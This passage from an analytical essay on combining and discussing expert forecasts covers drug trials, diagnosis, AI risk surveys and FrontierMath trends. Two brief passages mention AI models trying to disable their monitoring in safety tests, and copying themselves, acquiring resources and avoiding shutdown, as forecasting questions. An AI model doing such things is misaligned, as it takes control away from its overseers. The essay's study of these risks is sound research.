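That is nearly all the variation in their forecasts. Averaging the 137 people's forecasts removed it, so the pooled forecasts must have stayed fairly close to 34% for every trial. They scored almost exactly the same as answering 34% every time would have, so the better score required no knowledge of which drugs worked.

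The fall in the AUC probably means little, because with only 15 trials, one positive trial dropping five places in the ranking would account for the whole change.

Pooling can do more when the individual forecasts contain some information. Kimmelman and colleagues concluded from their five studies that the signal in expert forecasts is clearest when the forecasts are combined. Forecasts of policy experiments are also somewhat informative. For *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large randomized experiments, and 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies would work better.

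### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but keeps any error that the whole panel makes. If each expert's error has variance s² and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, the error of the mean of n experts has variance

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, this falls towards r × s² but never below it. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) measured where the true value fell within each expert's range of estimates, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts on the same panel. With that correlation, a panel of 11 has 45% of a single expert's error variance, and a panel of 100 still has 40%.

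Fiechter and Kornell showed the same limit in an experiment. They asked people to estimate how many stars, between 50 and 100, had appeared on a screen for two seconds. A second group did the same task after 12 practice rounds with feedback. The table gives the squared error as a proportion of the true number, calculated from Fiechter and Kornell's fitted curves.

| | One person | Mean of 10 people | Mean of unlimited people |
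|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.145 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Practice with feedback | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Averaging the answers of an unlimited number of people without practice would still leave an error of about 21%, the square root of 0.045. One person with practice did better, because practice corrected an error that most people shared and that averaging could not remove.

In medicine, for example, the neurologists' forecast of the stroke trial did far worse than its benchmark, even though it was already an average.

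### Why pooling works in diagnosis

Pooling has a much better record in diagnosis than in forecasting trials. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases that 2,069 doctors and medical students had solved online. Each person ranked possible diagnoses. The researchers gave one point to each person's first diagnosis, half a point to the second and a third of a point to the third, then added up the points across the group. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

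Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time, pairs 75%, groups of five about 80%, and groups of nine 85.6%. On cases within a medical specialty, single specialists got 66.3% right and pairs of nonspecialists got 77.7%. Part of the gain might come from the scoring, since some individuals may have listed fewer than three diagnoses while a group nearly always has three. But when Barnett and colleagues counted only the first choice of each person and group, groups of nine still beat individuals by almost 20 percentage points.

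Diagnosis differs from forecasting a trial because the answer already exists and the symptoms and test results point to it. One doctor may notice a clue that another misses. Wrong answers also tend to be spread over many diseases, so the correct diagnosis can rank first among the group's answers even if most of the group misses it.

A trial has only two possible results, so everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. If nine people each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right 73% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 27% of the time. Pooling yes-or-no answers therefore helps when individuals are better than chance and hurts when they are worse. Radiologists reading mammograms are better than chance, and *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that combining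 their independent readings caught more cancers than single radiologists did.

The accuracy of a group's members matters too. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested two rules in 2016, one following the majority and the other following the most confident doctor. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, accuracy should be a key criterion in choosing who joins a group. For example, if three doctors make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, more often than any one of them. If one is instead right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best member.

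Doctors' errors aren't independent. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 75.6% of the time, so shared mistakes eliminated about two thirds of the possible gain. People who had AI help during the task were more accurate, made more varied errors, and gained more from voting, even though AI advice could have led everyone into the same mistakes.

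Doctors and AI models can also contribute separate answers to a pool. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors with lists from five language models on 2,133 written cases. The combination beat groups of only doctors and groups of only models. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually improved a group slightly. Mixed groups did better because doctors and models made different mistakes, and doctors often knew the answer when the models failed. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, now very old, so doctors might add less to a group of current models.

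Showing doctors the AI's answer differs from pooling. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who saw AI advice corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses but sometimes gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Researchers who want independent survey answers should collect them before respondents see anyone else's, even if respondents can later discuss and revise them.

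Forecasts about AI fall somewhere between medical diagnoses and forecasts of trial results. In the XPT, the median was clearly more accurate than the typical participant, so pooling is worth doing. But even a large group cannot work out from present evidence whether humanity will go extinct by 2100.

### Mean, median and odds

The choice of rule makes little difference when everyone roughly agrees. It matters a great deal for risks, where answers can differ by a factor of thousands. Imagine that ten experts give these chances of an AI catastrophe:

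0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%

The mean is 9.8%. The median, halfway between 2% and 4%, is 3%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which involves converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the ten odds together, taking the tenth root, and converting the result back into a probability. This gives 1.9%, about a fifth of the mean.

The table shows what happens if one person gives a more extreme answer.

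| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 9.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 13.8% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 9.8% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. In the original panel, two people's answers account for three quarters of it. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very low and very high answers, and a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other nine people answer. Analysts can replace zeros with a small number, but then the result depends on the number they pick. The median does not depend on how extreme the outer answers are, which limits the effect of typing errors and careless responses, but also of a well-informed minority.

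The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If each has a different theory of how AI will develop, and each theory is equally likely to be correct, the probability of a catastrophe is the mean of their estimates. A government that trusts all ten experts equally and wants to know its expected losses should use the mean, 9.8%.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if the experts are all estimating the same number and err by similar factors in both directions. Suppose the right answer is 1%, one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%. The mean of their answers is about 5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.04%. Nobody knows whether disagreements about AI risk fit this description, and we would need forecasting scores from many resolved questions about rare events to find out.

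### One survey, two headlines

This matters for ESPAI's four questions about extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues, "disempowerment" means a loss of human power about as permanent and severe as extinction.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
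| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

One newspaper could correctly report the first row as a 5% risk, using the median, and another as a 16% risk, using the mean. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, so their average answer was at least 27%. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, because the standard error of the mean is only about 0.6 points.

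The mean is lower in the last row, perhaps because respondents to that question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who might otherwise have answered 60% would have had only 40% left for the other four outcomes.

The rule for combining answers can also change the apparent trend. Grace and colleagues report in the 2025 published version that the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in the 2022 survey to 9% in the 2023 survey, and that the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% both times, so anyone following only the median would have missed this fall in concern.

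LEAP's experts gave a median 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Comparing that median with ESPAI's 16% would mix two pooling rules and two different events. The pooling rule makes less difference when the forecasts are closer together. In the XPT, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Weighting the two groups equally gives 1.7% with the arithmetic mean and 1.1% with the geometric mean of the odds.

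Organizers of an AI survey should choose their main rule for combining answers before they collect any. The median is a sensible choice for describing what respondents think, as long as they report the mean next to it. They should also publish every answer without names, so that readers can try other rules.

### Pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) divides the effects of a rule for combining forecasts into changes in bias, information and noise. Averaging reduces noise but can waste information spread among different people.

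Three experts each start with a 50% estimate that an event will happen. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The mean of their estimates is now 70%, but someone who saw all three pieces of evidence should be more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

Analysts try to recover this lost confidence by "extremizing", which moves a pooled forecast away from 50%. They usually raise the odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

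new odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

In the example, a should be 3. But if the three experts had all read the same article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and a should be 1. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much information the experts share, which analysts normally estimate from past scores.

Extremizing would have made the oncologists' forecasts less accurate. With a = 2, a forecast of 34% becomes 21%. Since 40% of the trials succeeded, forecasting 21% for every trial would have scored about 0.28, nearly as bad as the average individual's score.

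For rare risks, even the direction in which to adjust the experts' average is uncertain. Suppose two experts each give a 3% chance of catastrophe. If both started at 50% and independent evidence reassured each of them, combining that evidence gives about 0.1%, the same result as extremizing with a = 2. If both started at 0.1% and independent evidence alarmed each of them, combining it gives about 49%. Analysts should not extremize a survey's estimates of catastrophic risk unless the survey records where its experts started and what changed their minds, because the 3% answers are identical in both cases.

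### Weighting experts by test questions

Weighting all experts equally gives a careless answer as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Analysts know the answers to these questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. Cooke's data cover 107 panels, with an average of 11 experts and 14 test questions per panel.

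For each question, an expert gives three values, which the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these targets by at least as much as this expert did. The table shows the results for three invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

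| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Statistical accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | |
| Dana | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 90% |
| Frank | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Eli | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.00001 | Almost 0% |

Each expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy. In practice, the method also rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well with vague answers. The analysts then use the weights to average the experts' full probability distributions for the questions that matter.

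These weights differ far more than the experts' results do. Frank's ranges contained 14 of the 20 answers and Dana's contained 18, yet Dana gets nine times Frank's weight. A perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as Frank about 10% of the time, so some of the difference in their results could be luck.

The results are nonetheless encouraging. Across 49 panels, Cooke reports an average error of 2.2 times the true value with performance weights, 3.8 times with equal weights, and 1,472 times when analysts simply averaged the experts' medians. A few enormous misses account for most of the last figure, because one expert who is wrong by a factor of a million can badly distort an average. Averaging whole distributions and then taking the median of the result limits this distortion, and ESPAI already combines its date forecasts this way.

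Cooke is assessing a method he invented, so independent evidence is useful. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) also recommends small crowds of people selected for their forecasting skill. In medicine, Zöller and colleagues set their weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. They could learn a separate weight for each AI model because each had diagnosed every case. But many doctors had diagnosed only one or a few cases, so the team had to give all the doctors the same weight. A survey that asks each expert only a few questions would have the same problem.

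Agreement among experts isn't a good substitute for test questions. Cooke found that agreement did not predict how well a panel would perform. Experts who agreed with the others tended to perform better when the panel was generally accurate and worse when it was generally inaccurate.

### Test questions about AI

Test questions are useful only if experts who do well on them also tend to do well on the questions that matter. An engineer's accuracy about one type of pump probably helps predict their accuracy about another. It is much less clear that accuracy in predicting next year's mathematics scores is related to accuracy in judging the risk of extinction. In the XPT, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views about risks by 2100, so weighting forecasters by it would have had little effect on the combined estimate.

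Weighting experts by their accuracy on recent benchmark questions would favor those who expected fast progress. If those experts also tend to worry more about AI, weighting would raise the panel's estimate of the risk, even though none of the questions concerned whether powerful AI is dangerous.

Better test questions would be more closely related to AI risk. A survey could ask how often a new model will try to disable its monitoring in a safety test whose results aren't public yet, or how many beginners will complete a laboratory task with AI help. Like practice questions, test questions should cover several subjects.

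Telling good forecasters from bad ones is harder still when the events are rare. A survey would need to ask each expert nearly 300 test questions to distinguish one whose 1% forecasts come true 1% of the time from one whose 1% forecasts come true 3% of the time. No AI survey has asked anywhere near that many.

For now, organizers should use performance weights only for questions that resemble the test questions, such as those about next year's benchmark scores, and should also publish the unweighted result. For catastrophic risks, they should give every respondent equal weight.

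## Letting experts discuss and revise

Pooling and weighting leave each expert's answer as it is. Organizers can also let experts see one another's answers, discuss them and revise their own. This can spread one person's mistake as easily as a fact that only one person knew.

### Three procedures

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire privately, without ever meeting, and the organizer sends everyone a summary of the answers without names. The experts then answer again, for one or more rounds. The original method aimed at consensus. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes a newer European version in which the organizer averages the final answers instead.

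The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings the experts together, in a room or by video, with a facilitator who knows the method. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, give the main steps:

1. The organizer gives every expert the same dossier of evidence.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a middle value, then the points that divide the range into three or four equally likely parts.
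3. The facilitator reveals the answers, and the experts explain why they differ.
4. The group agrees on the probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" might hold after hearing the discussion.
5. The facilitator fits a curve to those probabilities and checks that the group accepts it.

The observer is imaginary. Experts who still disagree can accept the result as a fair summary without giving up their own views.

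The third procedure is IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* compares it with four others for health care. The experts give private estimates, discuss them without having to agree, and then give new private estimates, which the organizer averages.

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA all start with private answers, which prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Delphi then shares a summary without showing who gave which answer, so a famous professor has no more influence than anyone else, but the summary can itself become an anchor, and the experts can't question each other. SHELF lets experts question each other, but the facilitator has to stop one person from dominating, and the single group answer may hide dissent. IDEA also allows open discussion and lets experts dissent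 privately at the end, though the most forceful speaker may already have influenced them.

SHELF also asks experts for the extremes first, to try to keep them from anchoring on their own best guess. Holzhauer and colleagues asked experts to imagine that a large study had found a value outside their range. Any expert who would then admit that the range was too narrow should widen it straight away.

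### Who changes their mind

Bojke and colleagues tested how people revise their answers. In a simulated clinic, 72 students watched the results of an imaginary pill over 25 days and estimated the share of all patients it would help. The researchers could calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data. They then showed each student a summary of what a group had supposedly answered.

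| The group's answer | Students who changed theirs |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the student's | 20% |
| Differed, and was equally certain | 54% |
| Differed, and was more certain | 61% |

In a second exercise, students saw the separate answers of three other people. When those three agreed, 53% of the students changed their answers, compared with 24% when the three disagreed.

Students revised their answers in response to other people's agreement and confidence. Those who had been less certain at first were more likely to revise, but those who had been less accurate were not. This is a problem for Delphi, because one argument for repeated rounds is that the least accurate people will change their answers the most.

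The experiment can't show whether revising helps, though, because the researchers invented the groups and always placed the group's answer nearer the truth than the student's. A real group can be just as united and confident when it is wrong.

### Agreeing more and doing worse

Suppose five experts forecast an event of a kind that happens half the time. The table shows their first answers and two ways a discussion could change them. Everyone could move halfway to the group's average, or everyone could move towards the answer given by Helen, the most senior member.

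| | First answers | Halfway to the average | Towards Helen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Ivan | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| Jun | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Kofi | 60% | 55% | 30% |
| Lena | 80% | 65% | 35% |
| Average forecast | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 60 points | 30 points | 15 points |
| Expected Brier score of the average forecast | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.298 |
| Average of the members' expected scores | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.301 |

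If every panel member moves halfway to the average, the members' own scores improve but the panel's average forecast doesn't change. The same holds for any fraction, as long as everyone moves by the same one, because the upward and downward moves cancel. An organizer who planned to average the answers anyway would have got the same forecast without the meeting.

Moving towards Helen produces the most agreement and the worst forecast. If such events happened only 20% of the time, the same shift would have improved the expected score from 0.25 to 0.17. The panel would agree just as closely in both cases, so an organizer can't tell from agreement alone whether the discussion improved the forecast. Agreement also tends to make people more confident. Bojke and colleagues cite earlier findings that experts who answer as a group are more confident than those who answer alone.

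### Structured discussion in health care

Health agencies rely heavily on expert judgment. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to fund, and a review found that 23 of 25 company submissions to NICE used expert judgment. Since 2022 NICE has preferred structured methods of collecting such judgments, and new Dutch guidelines require expert elicitation when important data are missing, according to Lumanity's *New guidance on HTA in the Netherlands*.

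*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) summarizes a reference protocol that Bojke and colleagues wrote for these decisions. At least five experts answer individually, preferably face to face with a facilitator. They then discuss their differences and may revise their answers, and the analyst averages their distributions with equal weights, a procedure close to IDEA. The researchers preferred individual answers partly because a group seeking consensus can erase real differences of opinion, such as those that come from experience with different kinds of patient.

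They also reviewed 16 existing guidelines and found that almost none of the choices had much evidence for or against them. The protocol is sensible, but it is based mainly on principles and practical limits rather than a record of accurate forecasts.

### Drug companies and their trials

The drug company GSK applied SHELF to more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016, as Dallow, Best and Montague (2017) report in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*. GSK used the results to calculate each planned trial's chance of success.

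Companies had often treated a trial's power as that chance. Power is the probability of a significant result if the treatment has the effect the planners assumed. GSK noticed that its large trials had a nominal power of 90%, while success rates across the industry were lower. The better figure, called assurance, averages the power over all the effects that experts consider possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a drug works as assumed and a 50% chance that it does nothing, in which case 2.5% of trials succeed by luck. The assurance is

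0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.46

In *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials*, Stylianou, Blanks and colleagues (2022) applied GSK's method to a planned trial in Kenya of whether rubbing sunflower seed oil on the skin of very small newborns prevents deaths. The panel gave the treatment a 66% chance of some benefit and thought that any benefit would reduce deaths by between 1% and 50%. The researchers then simulated a million trials and estimated a 47% chance of a positive result, meaning a significant reduction of at least 15%.

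The panel's answers give the same figure almost directly. The researchers treated every reduction from 1% to 50% as equally likely, and 35 of those 49 percentage points lie above 15%, so the chance of a reduction above 15% is about 0.66 × 35/49, or 47%. But the panel had given only the ends of the range. If its members thought small benefits were more likely than large ones, as many doctors would, 47% is too high.

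Dallow and colleagues report that when data were scarce, some experts described the effect they hoped to see instead of the one they expected. Facilitators challenged this and found it helpful to show how often similar drugs had succeeded. Other experts misunderstood quartiles and produced U-shaped curves, which made the middle values the least likely. GSK came to prefer having experts stack chips on a chart to show which values they thought most likely. The students in Bojke and colleagues' experiments also preferred chips, by about two to one, though the two methods were about equally accurate.

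Discussion was most clearly useful when it exposed a problem with the planned trial. In one session about a study in children, an outside expert pointed out that the drug was unlikely to help the patients the team had chosen. The others agreed that the study needed children whose disease was less well controlled, and everyone then forecast the effect in that group. If they had answered separately, without first reviewing the evidence together, they might have forecast the drug's effect in the original group.

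When the experts could not agree even on what an impartial observer would think, GSK gave its decision makers two or more distributions, with the reasons for each, because an average might not have matched any expert's view.

### A forecast that met its result

A company could get these planning benefits even if its probabilities were inaccurate, so wide use doesn't show that the forecasts are right. Published comparisons with trial results seem to be scarce.

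Holzhauer and colleagues describe a case from the drug company Novartis. In July 2019, five of its experts met for four hours to discuss fevipiprant, an asthma drug. Two of them worked on the drug. Its large trials were almost finished, but nobody at the meeting knew the results.

Earlier trials had shown that the drug lowered the number of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' mucus, but had not measured its effect on asthma attacks. The facilitator therefore asked how much the drug would reduce attacks if it lowered the cell count by 65%, and later repeated the question for other reductions. For 65%, the group agreed on a 30% chance that attacks would fall by less than 25%, a 50% chance that they would fall by less than 35%, and a 30% chance that they would fall by more than 40%. The group also forecast the drug's effect on the amount of air patients could breathe out in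 one second.

Novartis wanted at least 40% fewer attacks and a breathing improvement of at least 120 milliliters. The analysts used the experts' answers to calculate a 4% chance of success. With a lower target of 30% fewer attacks and no breathing requirement, the chance was 41%.

The trials did not show a significant effect on attacks, and Novartis did not seek approval for asthma. The forecast scores an excellent 0.002 (0.04²) on the original targets and 0.17 (0.41²) on the easier target. The company's benchmarks for similar drugs implied a 56% chance of getting from that stage to approval. That forecast would have scored 0.31, though approval alone is a less demanding goal.

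The panel was most clearly right about breathing, where it had almost ruled out reaching the target. Its forecast for attacks was less impressive, with a 90% range, assuming the 65% fall in cell count, that ran from a 12% to a 56% reduction and so fit very different results. The trials essentially excluded the 40% reduction that the panel had considered quite possible.

Holzhauer and colleagues rightly say they don't want to overemphasize one example. The panel met four years after the decision to start the large trials and used evidence that had appeared since, so the example doesn't show that a similar panel would have stopped the project in time. Companies may also be more willing to publish a forecast that turned out well.

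### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the Effective Altruism community. The 11 "skeptical" participants were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

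They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Median forecast at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median forecast at the end | 20% | 0.12% |

The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, but the concerned group's estimate was still 167 times the skeptics', down from 250 times at the start. The debate may not have caused even this small change, since many participants did not attribute their revisions to arguments they had heard.

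Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But nobody has tried it, and the institute itself asks whether more time or meeting in person would help.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should then lower their estimate only to x if it doesn't happen, where

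0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%

which gives x = 0.09%. The skeptics were therefore open to persuasion, but by evidence they didn't expect to see. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 points apart, one of the top cruxes would close the gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

The institute thinks the disagreement lies mostly in expectations about the more distant future and in general views of how the world works. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested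 that the weight given to such arguments may depend more on the position being defended than on taste, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain how it would happen.

Participants' peers may also influence their views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be reasonable if the peers are well informed, but it also means that the 11 people in a group don't provide 11 independent opinions.

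The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so an ordinary panel might converge more. The lack of agreement also doesn't show that the project failed. If both groups had settled on 5%, the project would have looked like a success, but one group might have given up a better estimate.

### When discussion is worth the time

The AI project took roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time, estimated by multiplying the median hours by the number of people. That is enough time for about 1,700 responses to a LEAP survey, at 44 minutes each. The Novartis meeting took 20 hours of the experts' time, plus the work of preparing the dossier. AI surveys can include a meeting like the Novartis one, and should do so where a conversation can correct an identifiable problem.

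Even a survey of thousands can benefit if a small group of experts meets beforehand to look for questions that people may misread. ESPAI's respondents gave dates 69 years apart for automating all tasks and for automating all occupations. A dozen of them could probably work out in an afternoon whether people had confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt. The organizers could then test a clearer wording on some of the next survey's respondents.

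Another is evidence that only some of the panel has seen. METR published its 3.1-hour result three days before a LEAP survey closed, when some panelists might already have answered. Sending everyone the result and reopening the question would have taken little effort. New evidence can also change people's forecasts when argument doesn't, as when some forecasters lowered their estimates of biological risk after the laboratory trial.

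Experts should give a private answer before any discussion and another one after it. In between, they can see the other experts' answers and reasons without names, and a facilitator can keep the discussion to the meaning of the question and the evidence. Anyone who changes an answer should say whether they had misread the question, learned a fact, or changed it because others disagreed. Changes made because others disagreed add no new information to the panel's average, so if they are the most common kind, the first answers are probably safer to use.

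Organizers should publish both rounds. As with training, they can test the effect of discussion by assigning it to a random half of the panel. On catastrophic risk, they should not press for a single number. If the panel is still split into two camps after the discussion, they can publish both views with the reasons for each, as GSK does.

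## Comparing the panel with simple rules and AI forecasters

A panel of experts is worth its cost only if it forecasts better than something cheaper. The cheapest alternative is a simple rule, such as answering with the base rate. AI systems are also an alternative, since on many short-term questions they now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters.

A skill score puts the comparison in one number:

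Skill = 1 − (panel's Brier score / benchmark's Brier score)

A positive skill score means the panel forecast better than the benchmark. On cancer trials, the oncologists had a Brier score of 0.29, where lower is better, against 0.19 for the algorithm trained on base rates, so their skill score was −0.53. Against a forecaster who always answers 50%, it was −0.16. The choice of benchmark changes the result a good deal, so organizers should name theirs before they see any outcomes.

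### Doctors against formulas

Psychologists have compared people's forecasts with those of formulas since the 1950s. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies of forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, the statistical methods consistently beat skilled people, and many clinical psychologists refused to believe it.

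The dispute was about how to combine information once it had been collected. A clinician weighs the facts informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues, while a formula gives them fixed weights. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons of the two methods and found that the formula almost always did at least as well. Clinicians were more accurate in at most 5% of them, according to a passage reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

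Many of these comparisons were close to ties, though. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a small average gap of 0.12 standard deviations across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance. The stronger argument for formulas is that they cost almost nothing to use and always produce the same result from the same facts.

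Diagnosis is the main medical exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 46 comparisons between doctors and scoring rules for conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and throat infections. In 36 of them, the doctors and the rule missed a similar share of cases. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms.

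Two of the largest studies concerned blood clots in the lungs. In both, about 7% of the patients had a clot.

| Patients | Method | Share of patients cleared | Cleared patients who had a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,940 | Doctors | 68% | 3.1% |
| 7,940 | Wells score | 69% | 3.2% |
| 8,138 | Doctors | 67% | 3.0% |
| 8,138 | PERC rule | 24% | 1.3% |

The Wells score and the doctors performed almost equally well. The PERC rule looks safer, but it cleared far fewer people. Sanders and colleagues think most such differences come from how cautious each method is, and a doctor told to clear only the safest quarter of patients would also miss fewer clots.

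Doctors did much better here than in the older studies, perhaps because they had examined the patients. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they had also recorded facts in a structured way without relying on the rule's result, which may have improved their judgment. These were often the same facts that the rule used. Most of the studies had weaknesses, but a common one would tend to favor the rule, because researchers scored it when they might already have known the diagnosis.

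Some researchers suggest that people should choose which facts matter and a formula should combine them. For AI, this is practical only where there are past cases to fit the formula to. There are plenty of old benchmark scores, but no past AI catastrophes.

### Predicting which drugs succeed

The simplest statistical model of drug approval multiplies the rates at which earlier products passed each stage. For a vaccine entering its final trials, this gave a 49% chance of approval. Other models can also include facts such as whether a company is paying for the trial, but they still leave out most of what specialists know about a particular drug.

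That knowledge can improve forecasts. Novartis's experts forecast the failure of the asthma drug fevipiprant much better than a forecast based on past approval rates did. Language models don't yet have a clear advantage over simple statistical methods, at least on the questions about treatment effects that Wang and colleagues tested.

Any test of an AI model on finished trials also has to rule out the possibility that the model saw the result during training or found it in a web search. Claude's AUC for predicting which trials would be completed was so high that researchers should check for this first. They can limit the test to trials that reported after the model's training data ended, block later web pages, and ask the model whether it remembers the result. Asking about trials that haven't reported yet is safer. The general forecasting benchmark ForecastBench works this way, as Epoch AI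 notes, so its answers cannot be in any model's training data.

### Three simple rules for AI

There are at least three simple rules to choose from when forecasting AI: nothing will change, the current trend will continue, or AI will turn out like earlier technologies.

FrontierMath, the test of hard mathematics problems, shows how far apart the first two can be. The best score was 24% at the end of 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025. The no-change rule gives 40% for any later date. The trend rule depends on the scale. On the ordinary scale, the score rose by 16 percentage points in a year, so it should rise by another 16 in the next. The log-odds scale uses

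log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. A score of 24% has log-odds of −1.15 and one of 40% has −0.41, a rise of 0.75 a year. Adding 0.75 each year and converting back gives a curve that flattens as it nears 100%.

| Rule | September 2026 | End of 2030 | Reaches 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 40% | Never |
| Trend, ordinary scale | 52% | 120% | Mid-2029 |
| Trend, log-odds scale | 54% | 97% | Early 2030 |
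| Actual best score | 94% | | September 2026 |

All three forecasts for September 2026 were much too low. The log-odds scale avoided the impossible score of 120% but wasn't more accurate about when AI would reach 94%.

The choice of scale matters more when scores start low. A rise from 5% to 10% is the same step in log-odds as a rise from 24% to 40%. If a score rose from 5% to 10% in one year, three more years at that pace would take it to 25% on the ordinary scale and 51% on the log-odds scale. Todd attributes some forecasts of overly slow progress to missing this point, and reports doing better after correcting the mistake.

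Forecasters must also decide when the trend began. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, which turned out to be too slow. "The trend continues" is a different rule for each start date, and someone who picks the date after seeing the results can make almost any panel look good or bad by comparison.

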